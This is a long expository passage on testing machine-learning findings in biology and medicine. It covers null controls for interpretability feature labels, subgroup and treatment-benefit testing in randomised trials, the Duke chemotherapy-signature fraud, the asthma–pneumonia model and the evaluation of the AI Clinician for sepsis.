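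Suppose two activations are always equal, but the network uses only the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone does not affect the output. Guo and colleagues proved more generally that a network's response to a change cannot be determined from ordinary inputs if those inputs never produce that change. Lowering the FDR or adding more inputs of the same kind doesn't solve this problem.

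*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often a label based on association survives such an experiment. It labelled each internal feature with the next word whose frequency rose most, relative to its usual level, when the feature was active, and accepted the label if the word became more than four times as common as usual. This test rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features. The study then removed 405 strongly labelled features one at a time and checked whether predictions of the matching word worsened more than other predictions. They did for 45% of these features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity.

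The other 55% may still be correct, because in half of the model configurations the removal test did not work reliably even on directions chosen to affect the word. Activating a feature where it was normally inactive supported 65% of the labels. An association is therefore informative, but researchers still have to test the effect they want to claim.

### Controls in biological models

Biological foundation models show the same gap. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to study two models of gene activity in single cells, and found 82,525 internal features in one of them, Geneformer. For each feature, Kendiukhov tested whether the 20 genes that activated it most matched known groups of genes, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the FDR at 5%. Of the features, 52.4% matched at least one group.

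This shows that many internal features respond to genes that biologists already consider related, but not that Geneformer has learned how genes control one another. To test whether it had, Kendiukhov used data from cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of a single gene. The genes included 48 that produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. The internal features that changed matched the transcription factor's known targets for only three of the 48. Training the autoencoder on a wider range of cells raised this to five at best. The databases of known targets are incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

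Attention is the part of a network that determines how strongly it combines information about different genes. Researchers sometimes interpret strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether attention could predict which genes would change after researchers suppressed another gene. Geneformer's attention had an AUROC of 0.70, the same as correlation between the genes. Measuring only how much each gene's activity varies between cells gave 0.88, and adding attention to simple measures like this one did not improve the predictions. In a second type of cell, attention did better than correlation but worse than the simple measures.

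The choice of control can decide whether a finding survives. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, had an AI system propose and test 141 hypotheses about how these models arrange genes internally. About 27 gave positive results against their first control, often a random shuffle, but fewer than 15 survived the strictest comparison, which combined several controls. One control compared only pairs of genes with similar co-activity, because genes that are active together also tend to be close together in the model.

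Formal FDR control for internal features still seems rare in models of proteins and DNA sequences, but some recent studies include useful controls. *RumiFold* (2026) reports that 13.7% of a protein model's internal features matched a known biological label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder. If labels match by accident at the untrained autoencoder's rate, about 8% of the labelled features could be accidental. But this comparison tests the autoencoder's training, and testing what the protein model learned would require comparing it with a version that has random weights.

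*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also examined ESM-2, a family of protein models, to see whether researchers can match one set of activations to another. Standard measures of similarity accepted 12 of 15 deliberately false matches. All 15 were rejected when the paper added a second check, which tested whether a change to one set had the expected effect through the other.

*What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) used a simpler control, the counts of every six-letter sequence in the DNA. In this test, adding a model's activations to these counts improved predictions clearly for one of five models, slightly for another, and not at all for the other three.

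## How can a model's claim about who benefits from a treatment be tested?

Researchers can use one part of a randomised trial to rank patients by the benefit a model predicts for them, and another part to check whether treatment helps the top-ranked patients more than the bottom-ranked ones. This test is valid even if the model is wrong. But it needs far more patients than a test of the average effect, so a trial designed to measure that effect is usually too small.

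Treatment-effect heterogeneity is variation between patients in how much a treatment helps or harms them. Models often seem to find it in the data they learned from, but these findings have held up poorly in several large tests on other data.

### High risk is not high benefit

Many medical models predict who will do badly, which is different from predicting who will gain from treatment. Suppose a drug has these effects on two types of patient:

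| | Risk of death without the drug | Risk of death with the drug | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill patients | 40% | 39% | 1 point |
| Moderately ill patients | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

An accurate model of the risk of death would rank the very ill patients highest, even though the drug helps the others much more. A feature is prognostic if it predicts the outcome regardless of treatment, and predictive if it predicts how much difference the treatment makes.

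Doctors often use risk as a stand-in for benefit. This works if a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that prevents a quarter of deaths saves 10 in 100 patients whose risk is 40%, but only 2.5 in 100 whose risk is 10%. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers usually have much more data for predicting risk than for predicting benefit, but warns that some patients may be too sick to benefit. Researchers therefore need to check whether risk is a good guide for each treatment.

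Claims about who benefits from a treatment are difficult to test because nobody can observe how much it helped a particular patient. If someone takes a drug and survives, we don't know whether they would have survived without it. Wager and Athey (2015) explain in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* that researchers therefore cannot score predictions of benefit patient by patient on held-out data, as they can with predicted diagnoses.

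A randomised trial can estimate a treatment's average effect in a group. The treated and untreated members are alike on average, so the difference between their death rates estimates how much the treatment changes the group's risk of death. The trial doesn't show which members benefited. A drug that lowers deaths by 5 in 100 might save five people in every 100 and harm nobody, or save 15 and kill ten.

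### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals. Within five weeks, 9.4% of those given aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo.

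The researchers then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed slightly harmful to people born under Gemini or Libra, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo. For the other ten signs, it cut the odds of death by 28%. The gap between the two results is about three standard errors, which would give a p-value of about 0.002 if someone had named Gemini and Libra in advance. But there are 66 possible pairs of signs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the p-value above 0.1.

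An earlier heart attack trial, ISIS-1, gave equally odd results for the drug atenolol. The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group (EBCTCG) reports in *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"* that atenolol reduced deaths in the first day or so by 71% among patients born under Leo, while no other star sign showed a significant benefit by itself. Over the first week, Scorpio was the only sign that showed a significant benefit by itself.

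Chance can make a treatment seem to work differently in medically plausible subgroups, just as it did for star signs in ISIS-2. In the same trial, aspirin also appeared not to reduce deaths in people with diabetes or a previous heart attack, and those differences were about as large as the one for star signs. The ISIS-2 group rejected both findings. Among people with a previous heart attack, aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks (38 in 1,454 patients, compared with 66 in 1,483 on placebo). The group advised doctors to give more weight to the overall result than to the result in any one subgroup.

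Some differences between subgroups are real. Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, cut the odds of death by 35% in patients who entered the ISIS-2 trial within four hours of the start of their pain, and by 16% in those who entered after five to twelve hours. The researchers had planned this comparison before the trial, and six trials combined also showed a larger benefit from early treatment.

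### Why most trials are too small

Suppose a trial treats half of its 1,800 patients, and the treatment lowers the death rate from 20% to 15%. The standard error of this 5-point effect is about 1.8 points, so the effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. This gives the trial 80% power at the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The researchers now want to know whether the treatment works better in the older half of the patients than in the younger half. This difference is an interaction between treatment and age. Its standard error is 3.6 points, twice that of the main effect, as with the interaction between two genes.

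If the treatment really lowers the death rate by 6.25 percentage points in older patients and 3.75 in younger ones, the difference of 2.5 points is half the main effect. That difference is 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the trial has about 10% power to detect it. Raising the power to 80% would take 16 times as many patients, or about 29,000.

The differences that reach significance will look too large. An observed difference has to be at least 7 points to be significant, which is almost three times the true difference. Significant differences in the right direction will average about 8.7 points.

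Testing the treatment separately in each half and comparing the p-values is a common but worse method. Each test uses only half the patients, so its power falls to about 51%. Even if the treatment works equally well in both halves, about half of such trials would therefore find a significant effect in only one half.

### Causal forests and honest splitting

A causal forest is a random forest adapted to predict treatment effects instead of outcomes. Its trees split patients into groups whose treatment effects seem to differ most. In each final group, called a leaf, the estimated effect is the average outcome of treated patients minus that of untreated patients.

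A tree that uses the same patients to choose its splits and to estimate the effects will exaggerate the differences between its leaves. In 2016, Athey and Imbens proposed a solution they called honesty, which uses half of the patients to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. If a drug works equally well for everyone, the groups in an honest tree will still seem to differ in the first half, but on average the difference will disappear in the second.

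A causal forest averages many such trees, each built from a random subsample of the patients. Wager and Athey proved that, in large samples, an honest forest's prediction for a given type of patient is approximately normally distributed around the true effect, so researchers can compute a confidence interval for that effect. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, object that this result requires very few features, which rules out many real datasets. *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) adds that a common formula for a forest's variance leaves out the largest error, which arises because trees of limited depth only approximate the true pattern.

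Like any data splitting, honesty leaves fewer patients for each task. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) left honesty out of its main simulations because honesty needs large samples. The paper cites earlier simulations, designed to resemble a randomised trial, in which forests without honesty did better.

Honesty applies only within each tree. A patient who supplies an estimate for one tree may help choose the splits in another, so researchers still need to test the forest's ranking on patients it did not use. They need to test the features it appears to rely on in the same way. *Identifying systemic vulnerability phenotypes associated with programmed regimens in frozen embryo transfer*, a re-analysis of a fertility trial, used importance scores from a forest of 2,000 trees to identify the characteristics that contributed most to differences in treatment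 effect. Some characteristic will have the highest score even if the treatment affects everyone equally.

### Testing a ranking on the other half of a trial

Chernozhukov and colleagues treat a model's predictions as a rough guide and test whether they are useful, without trying to prove them correct. Suppose a trial has 800 patients. The researchers train any model they like on 400 of them, use it to predict the benefit for each of the other 400, and sort those 400 by predicted benefit into four groups, each with 50 treated and 50 untreated patients.

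| Group in the test half | Predicted fall in death rate | Deaths, treated | Deaths, untreated | Observed fall in death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted benefit | 24 points | 8 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 16 points |
| Second | 12 points | 9 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 10 points |
| Third | 4 points | 10 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 6 points |
| Lowest predicted benefit | −8 points | 12 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 0 points |

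**The sorted-group test** compares the observed effects in the highest and lowest groups. Here the difference is 16 points, with a standard error of 12, which gives a p-value of about 0.18. Chance could easily have produced a ranking that looks this good. If a trial of 3,200 patients gave the same percentages, the standard error would be 6 points and the p-value about 0.008.

**The best-linear-predictor test** measures how much the real benefit rises for each one-point rise in the predicted benefit. A slope of 1 means the predicted differences between patients are the right size on average, and a slope of 0 means the predictions have no linear relationship with the real benefit. The slope in this example is 0.5, so the model exaggerated the differences by a factor of two. With a standard error of about 0.36, the slope is not significantly different from zero either. The actual test uses each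 patient's prediction, which is more precise than the four group averages used here.

The **rank-weighted average treatment effect (RATE)**, which Yadlowsky and colleagues introduced, uses the whole ranking. It measures how much larger the average effect would be if doctors treated only the top-ranked patients. The average effect is 8 points over all 400 patients, 16 in the top quarter, 13 in the top half and 10.7 in the top three quarters. These three groups exceed the overall average by 8, 5 and 2.7 points, and the difference for the full group is 0. The average of the four differences, 3.9 points, is a rough version of one RATE. If the ranking were unrelated to benefit, the true value would be zero.

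Researchers can weight these advantages differently. The simple average works better when a few patients gain a lot, while the Qini coefficient, which gives more weight to larger groups, works better when many patients gain. They should choose one before they see the results. A RATE depends only on the order of the patients, so it can also test a ranking by risk or a rule that a doctor wrote.

None of these tests requires the model to be right, because they compare treated and untreated patients who were assigned at random. A bad model lowers the tests' power but doesn't make false findings more common. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that machine learning may fail to find real differences when a trial has many features and few patients.

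The result depends on the random split, so researchers might try different splits until one supports what they already believe. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis over many random splits, take the median p-value and double it. They treat confidence intervals similarly. They also compare the average characteristics of the patients with the highest and lowest predicted benefit, which shows doctors who seems to gain.

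### Five rules for treating blood pressure

Yadlowsky and colleagues applied their test to two large trials of intensive blood pressure treatment, which aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 instead of 140. In SPRINT, with 9,361 participants, intensive treatment lowered the risk of major cardiovascular events by 25%. In ACCORD-BP, whose 4,733 participants all had type 2 diabetes, the reduction was 12% and not statistically significant. Several researchers had suggested that the trials disagreed because some types of patient benefit more than others.

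The team tested five rules for deciding who should get intensive treatment first. Two, including a causal forest, predicted benefit, and three predicted cardiovascular risk. If a rule needed training, they trained it on one trial and tested it on the other. No rule had a RATE significantly different from zero in either trial, with p-values from 0.13 to 0.83. The causal forest's estimated RATE was positive in one trial and negative in the other.

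Two earlier studies had reported differences in benefit in these trials. After corresponding with their authors, Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that problems in the methods or reporting would tend to invalidate some of those findings. Their own result does not show that everyone benefits equally, because the confidence intervals were wide and even these trials may have been too small to detect differences.

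The same test gave clear results in a much larger advertising experiment, with 320,000 people for training and another 320,000 for testing. Ranking people by predicted benefit identified those on whom the adverts had more effect, and so did ranking them by their predicted outcome without advertising.

### Three analyses of one diabetes trial

The Look AHEAD trial randomly assigned 5,145 people with type 2 diabetes and excess weight to an intensive programme of diet and exercise or to a few education sessions. After about ten years, the programme had not significantly reduced cardiovascular events. In 2017, a team at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York re-analysed the trial to see whether the programme had helped some people and harmed others, which the average result would not show.

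The team trained a causal forest on 2,450 participants, used it to define two groups, and then compared those groups among the other 2,451 participants. People in the smaller group had well-controlled diabetes, with an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) below 6.8%, but rated their general health as poor. Everyone else was in the larger group, which made up 86% of the test half. In the larger group, 16% of people on the programme had a cardiovascular event, compared with 19% of those not on it. In the smaller group, the figures were 16% and 8%, so the programme seemed to harm people in that group.

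This was a proper test on held-out data, and the two effects differed by nearly 11 points, about 2.8 standard errors. But the smaller group had only 350 people and 42 events. The larger group combined everyone with a higher HbA1c and the healthier people with a lower one, so the test could not show that each of these subgroups benefited.

Mount Sinai announced that 85% of participants had experienced a significant reduction in cardiovascular illness and death. The data showed only an average benefit in a group that made up about 85% of participants. For every 29 people in that group who took part in the programme, about one fewer had an event.

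Later analyses suggested a different pattern. Bancks, Pilla and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Lifestyle Intervention With Risk for Cardiovascular Events*, divided all 5,145 participants into five groups by HbA1c. The programme lowered the rate of cardiovascular events by 32% in the group with the lowest HbA1c and by 20% in the next group. It had no clear effect in the next two groups, and raised the rate by 27% in the group with the highest HbA1c. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people with poorly controlled diabetes benefited.

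*Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses* (Komura, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues, 2025) used another type of causal forest on 4,597 of the participants. It found a significant benefit, a reduction of 3.2 percentage points in events over seven years, only in people with no history of cardiovascular disease and an HbA1c below 7%. This result is closer to that of Bancks and colleagues than to the Mount Sinai team's. However, the study used the same people to identify the groups and to estimate the effects, so it probably exaggerates the differences between groups.

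The two later studies don't settle the question, because they used patients from the same trial. Bancks and colleagues decided to study HbA1c by itself after an earlier analysis had shown harm in a high-HbA1c cluster of these participants. Their p-value for the difference, below 0.0001, doesn't account for that choice. They call their findings exploratory and suggest that doctors may have detected more of the milder events in people on the programme because they watched them more closely. In the high-HbA1c group, the programme was associated with more non-fatal events but fewer cardiovascular deaths.

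### Predictions that failed in other trials

A test on held-out patients from the same trial can't show whether a model will work elsewhere. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) studied this using five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The models used 217 variables, including symptoms, blood tests and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo, to predict which of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks.

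They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing:

| Where they tested the model | Average balanced accuracy | Tests significantly better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| On held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| On a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| On one trial after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

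The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 is due to overfitting, and cross-validation detected it. The further fall to 0.54 appeared only when the models were tested on other trials. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may not have recorded the right information, or outcomes may depend on local circumstances. The trials covered teenagers, older adults, people in their first episode and people with long-standing illness, and remission rates ranged from 24% to 47%. But the models did little better even between the most similar trials.

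These models predicted who would get better, not who would gain more from a drug than from a placebo. Predicting benefit is usually harder because it depends on the difference between a patient's outcomes on the drug and on placebo, and researchers observe only one of the two. The results are therefore a reason for caution about models of benefit, but they do not test such models directly.

Other models of antipsychotic response have done better. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports models that worked in two groups of patients from different places and at very different stages of illness. Models therefore don't always perform poorly in other trials, but predicting a patient's response is again not the same as predicting a drug's benefit.

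### Do machine-learned subgroups replicate?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no general review of how often subgroups found by machine learning replicate in new trials. A recent review of one field suggests that, for many studies, replication would not yet settle who benefits from which treatment. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* reviewed models meant to help doctors choose between antidepressants and found that most studies did not formally separate prognostic features from predictive ones. If a feature predicts recovery equally well on every drug, that finding can replicate perfectly without helping doctors choose between the drugs.

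Some of the studies trained a separate model for each drug and compared the results. The review warns that differences between such models may come from noise, as they would if two teams trained the same model on different patients. Studies that used clustering or general prediction models mostly found prognostic patterns and compared treatments only afterwards.

The most direct evidence came from Iniesta and colleagues, who trained models on patients taking either escitalopram or nortriptyline, then tested each model on patients taking the other drug. The models explained almost none of the variation in those patients' outcomes. They could have failed because they had learned something specific to each drug, or because they had learned only noise. To rule out noise, researchers also have to show that each model works for new patients taking the drug it was trained on. According to the review,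 a second study by the same group, with more genetic data, confirmed drug-specific predictions in a validation test.

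## What has happened when treatment followed a model's findings?

Three cancer trials at Duke University used gene signatures to choose patients' chemotherapy, but the signatures did not work. The errors included reversed labels and altered patient records, which FDR control would not have caught. In a study of pneumonia, researchers spotted a dangerous pattern in a simple model and decided not to use a more accurate but unreadable model on patients. A system that recommends doses for sepsis shows how hard it is to judge treatment advice using old records.

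How certain a finding has to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Checklists and regulators mostly assess how well a model predicts, not whether the features it relies on are real discoveries.

### The Duke signatures

Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues reported in *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics* (2006) that gene activity in a tumour could predict which drugs would work against it. They used a public panel of about 60 cancer cell lines that laboratories had already tested against every common chemotherapy drug. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and resistant cell lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and built a model from those genes to predict how patients would respond.

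Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method, so they asked the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes to check it. Because the published descriptions were too vague to follow, the two worked backwards from the published figures and data files to infer what the Duke team had done. They found several simple errors (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009, *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*).

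The list for the drug cisplatin named the wrong genes because someone had shifted the names by one row. Correcting the shift explained 41 of the 45 entries. The other four were DNA-repair genes, including ERCC1 and ERCC4, which the Duke team had cited as evidence that the signature made biological sense. The team's software selected none of the four, and two were not on the chip that had produced the data.

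**Reversed labels.** The Duke team tested its signature for doxorubicin on 122 leukaemia samples and reported 23 as sensitive to the drug and 99 as resistant. The study that supplied the samples had reported 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant. Baggerly and Coombes found the two labels swapped at least once for every drug they could check in more than one source.

A test whose labels are reversed is worse than no test. Suppose half of all patients respond only to drug A and the other half only to drug B. If doctors follow a test that is right 80% of the time, 80% of patients get the drug that works for them. If the test's labels are reversed, only 20% do, compared with 50% if doctors choose by tossing a coin.

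**Duplicates.** Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct. One appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times.

A later study tested the signatures on breast cancer patients from a trial of two drug combinations. The laboratory had processed all the samples from one treatment group before those from the other, and on a different scanner, so treatment was confounded with processing. The highest AUROC the study reported for a single drug was 0.943. When Baggerly and Coombes tried to reproduce the predictions for that drug, they got 0.348, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

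They also tried the method without these errors, and it did no better than chance.

### How the signatures reached patients

Duke opened its trials in 2007 and 2008. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), 56 people with early breast cancer, 47 with advanced lung cancer and 24 with early lung cancer had enrolled by July 2010. Baggerly and Coombes had been writing to the Duke team since November 2006. *Nature Medicine* published their first letter in 2007, along with a reply in which Potti and Nevins defended the method, but several journals rejected later letters.

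Duke controlled the process poorly. In March 2008, Potti wrote in a grant application that it was probably premature to use the signature for pemetrexed to sort patients, but one of the lung cancer trials was already doing so.

In October 2009, Duke suspended the trials and asked two outside statisticians to review the method, after Baggerly and Coombes published their analysis and the National Cancer Institute raised concerns. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke a report of new errors, including that all the validation samples were mislabelled. Duke's leaders withheld the report at Nevins's request because they thought it might bias the reviewers. The reviewers could not find a description detailed enough to reproduce the results, but called the approach "viable and likely to succeed". They also believed that no trial was using the pemetrexed signature. Duke restarted the trials in early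 2010.

The National Cancer Institute then asked for the data behind the cisplatin signature and could not reproduce the results. William Barry, a Duke statistician, found that the drug-sensitivity measurements sent to the institute differed from the originals. The signature's predictions were significantly associated with the false measurements, but not at all with the true ones. Duke suspended the trials again in July 2010 and later ended them.

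The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) concluded that Potti had altered datasets to make the signatures look more accurate. He had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients in one dataset and switched the recurrence status of 46 of 89 samples in another. He had also claimed in a grant application that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only four had enrolled and none had responded. Nine papers named in the findings were retracted. Potti settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

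Baggerly and Coombes at first described the problems as simple mistakes. After the ruling, Coombes told The Cancer Letter (*ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played*, 2015) that someone must have falsified the data, because the changes to patients' responses always favoured the predictions.

### What FDR control would have caught

Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) would have helped a little. The Duke team used a fixed number of top genes for each drug, such as 50 for docetaxel, without explaining the number. In *Genomic signatures based on the NCI60 cell lines do not predict*, Coombes, Wang and Baggerly made their own docetaxel lists from three sets of measurements of the same cell lines. The estimated FDR for the top 50 genes was 4%, 13% and 28% in the three sets, so a 10% limit would have shortened two of the three lists. Any two of the lists shared only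 four to seven genes.

But even the list with an FDR of 4% did not lead to a useful test. The null hypothesis for each gene was that its activity does not differ between sensitive and resistant cell lines. Most of the 50 genes probably did differ, but the test had to predict how patients would respond. One of Coombes and colleagues' models correctly predicted the responses of 13 of 24 women with breast cancer, no better than predicting resistance for everyone. They also built models from randomly chosen cell lines with arbitrary labels, and 74% of these did better than a model based on the Duke team's choice of lines.

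The original software also wrongly processed the training and test data together. It did not select 19 of the 50 genes on the published docetaxel list. An earlier study had named 14 of those 19 as useful for separating responders from non-responders among the same breast cancer patients that the Duke team used as test data.

| Failure | Would FDR control have caught it? | What could have caught it |
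|---|---|---|
| Listed genes that did not differ between cell lines | Yes, with correct p-values | Rerunning the analysis |
| Gene names shifted by one row | No, because the p-values come from the numbers, not the names | Running the code on the original data |
| Sensitive and resistant groups reversed | No, because a two-sided p-value is the same in both directions | Comparing the labels with the source |
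| Test data used in building the model | No | Fixing the model before opening the test data |
| Treatment groups processed at different times | No | Mixing the groups in every batch |
| Differences in cell lines that do not carry over to patients | No | Testing new patients |
| Altered patient records | No | Having someone outside the team hold the outcomes |

The alterations were also hard to spot by eye. In the dataset of 133 patients, 12 responders were labeled as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders, so the totals still matched the original study. The microbiome researchers who withdrew their work on drug response had started from faulty data too, though nobody had falsified it.

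The Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers developing tests based on many genes or other molecules settle every step of the calculation before confirming the test on independent samples, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes. It also recommended that they share their data and code, validate the test in a certified laboratory and consult the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using it to direct treatment. An independent, blinded test would probably have stopped the Duke signatures. Nevins had claimed that the breast cancer study was such a test, but the study's co-authors said it had never been blinded.

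### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the results. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

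Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than the average pneumonia patient, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose 5% of them died with intensive care, compared with 11% of all pneumonia patients, but 20% would have died at home. A model trained on these hospitals' records would correctly predict a low risk under the usual care. A doctor who used that prediction to send asthma patients home would raise their risk from 5% to 20%.

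Neither FDR control nor a test on held-out patients would have exposed the danger, because the link between asthma and survival was not due to chance and the held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care. An importance score without a direction, such as permutation importance, would have shown only that the model's predictions depended on asthma.

The researchers decided not to try the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they did not know what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. They used a logistic regression model instead. That model contained the same error about asthma, but they could fix it by changing a single weight.

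Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible model that people could still read, using 9,847 patients for training and another 4,352 for testing. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each part and redraw or remove it. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest on these data, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.846. It again lowered the predicted risk for people with asthma, and did the same for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* also lists heart disease, and notes that nobody had noticed the patterns other than asthma in the 1990s because the rule-based method had not learned them.

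Reading a model can therefore prevent harm, but only if someone recognises the problem. Although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, they might have accepted an equally misleading pattern for a less familiar condition. Deleting asthma from the model's features may not be enough, because a retrained model could partly replace it with a related feature such as wheezing.

### The AI Clinician

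Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns which actions lead to the best long-term result. Their system, the AI Clinician, sorts patients into 750 states by their condition. Every four hours, it recommends the doses that it estimates will give the best chance of surviving for 90 days. On average, it recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors had given.

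Nobody had treated the patients in the records according to this advice, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened. They used importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the system would have recommended. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) warns that all methods of this kind are unreliable for sepsis. One reason is that few patients received every treatment a new policy would recommend. The records contained about 14 decisions per patient. If the doctor and the system had a 50% chance of agreeing on each decision, independently of the other decisions, they would agree on all 14 for only one patient in about 16,000.

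The patients who do match may also be unusual. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are mildly ill and get no drugs, and 5% of them die. The other 80 are very ill and get drugs, and 30% of them die. Overall, 25% die. A policy of never giving drugs matches only the mildly ill patients, so importance sampling would estimate that it cuts the death rate from 25% to 5%.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician and found that a policy of giving no drugs usually had a better estimated score than the doctors. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem and therefore avoids such estimates.

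Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied to Jeter and colleagues with several points:

- Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so they had not reproduced the original analysis.
- The no-drug policy scores well only because the method compares it with the healthiest patients. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors do, so the same bias cannot explain its score.
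- The system mostly recommends treatments that doctors already use. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.
- A simulation based on their model predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' own treatment, almost exactly the real rate of 22.5%.

The first point is fair. The second shows that the AI Clinician is not simply a no-drug policy, but it does not show that the system's score is correct, since the patients who matched its advice could differ from the others in some other way. The third point also means that in 237 states, at most 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, so there is little evidence about that treatment's effects in those states. The simulation checks the model's predictions for what doctors already did, but not for what would happen if they followed the system.

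Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing first. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) still treated as an open question whether doctors working with such a system would do better than doctors working alone. It also cited an estimate that models of this kind could cut the death rate from about 13% to about 5%. A randomised trial would need only about 400 patients to have 80% power to detect a drop that large.

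### Why one error rate does not suit every decision

A 10% limit on the false discovery rate can be too strict for one decision and too lenient for another. Suppose a gene has a 10% chance of being a useful drug target, a laboratory test costs $2,000, and finding a real target is worth $100,000. The expected benefit of the test is $10,000, which exceeds its cost, so it is worth doing even though the finding is probably false. If the test cost $50,000, the chance would have to be at least 50% to justify it.

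Suppose a drug prevents 500 deaths for every 10,000 patients. A model suggests that the drug does not help a certain type of patient, and this finding has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, the drug's side effects kill 20 of every 10,000 such patients for no benefit. If it is false, withholding the drug from 10,000 of them would lead to 500 deaths. On average, withholding it would therefore prevent 18 deaths (90% of 20) and lead to 50 (10% of 500). Doctors should keep giving these patients the drug, even though the finding is probably true.

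Withholding the drug would be better if its side effects were more dangerous. If they killed 200 of every 10,000 patients who did not benefit, withholding it would save 180 lives on average but lose 50.

| Decision | Gain if the finding is true | Loss if it is false | Chance of being true needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a $2,000 test | $98,000 | $2,000 | 2% |
| Run a $50,000 test | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
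| Withhold a drug with dangerous side effects | 200 lives | 500 lives | 71% |
| Withhold a drug with mild side effects | 20 lives | 500 lives | 96% |

Neither an FDR nor a p-value gives the chance that a particular finding is true. This matters a great deal when doctors base treatment on a single subgroup finding, though hardly at all when a finding only leads to an inexpensive test. Doctors also have to consider how plausible the finding was beforehand and whether a test in new patients confirmed that the treatment's benefit differs between the subgroup and other patients.

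### What the rules require

The main reporting checklists concentrate on prediction. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 main items for studies of clinical prediction models. Researchers report where their data came from, how they built the model and how well it performs, with confidence intervals. REFORMS, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped develop, was also published in 2024 and has 32 items for any science based on machine learning. They include questions about data leakage and about whether the assumptions of any statistical tests hold. Neither checklist limits false findings among the features a paper calls important, so researchers could complete both and still present the top twenty genes by SHAP as discoveries.

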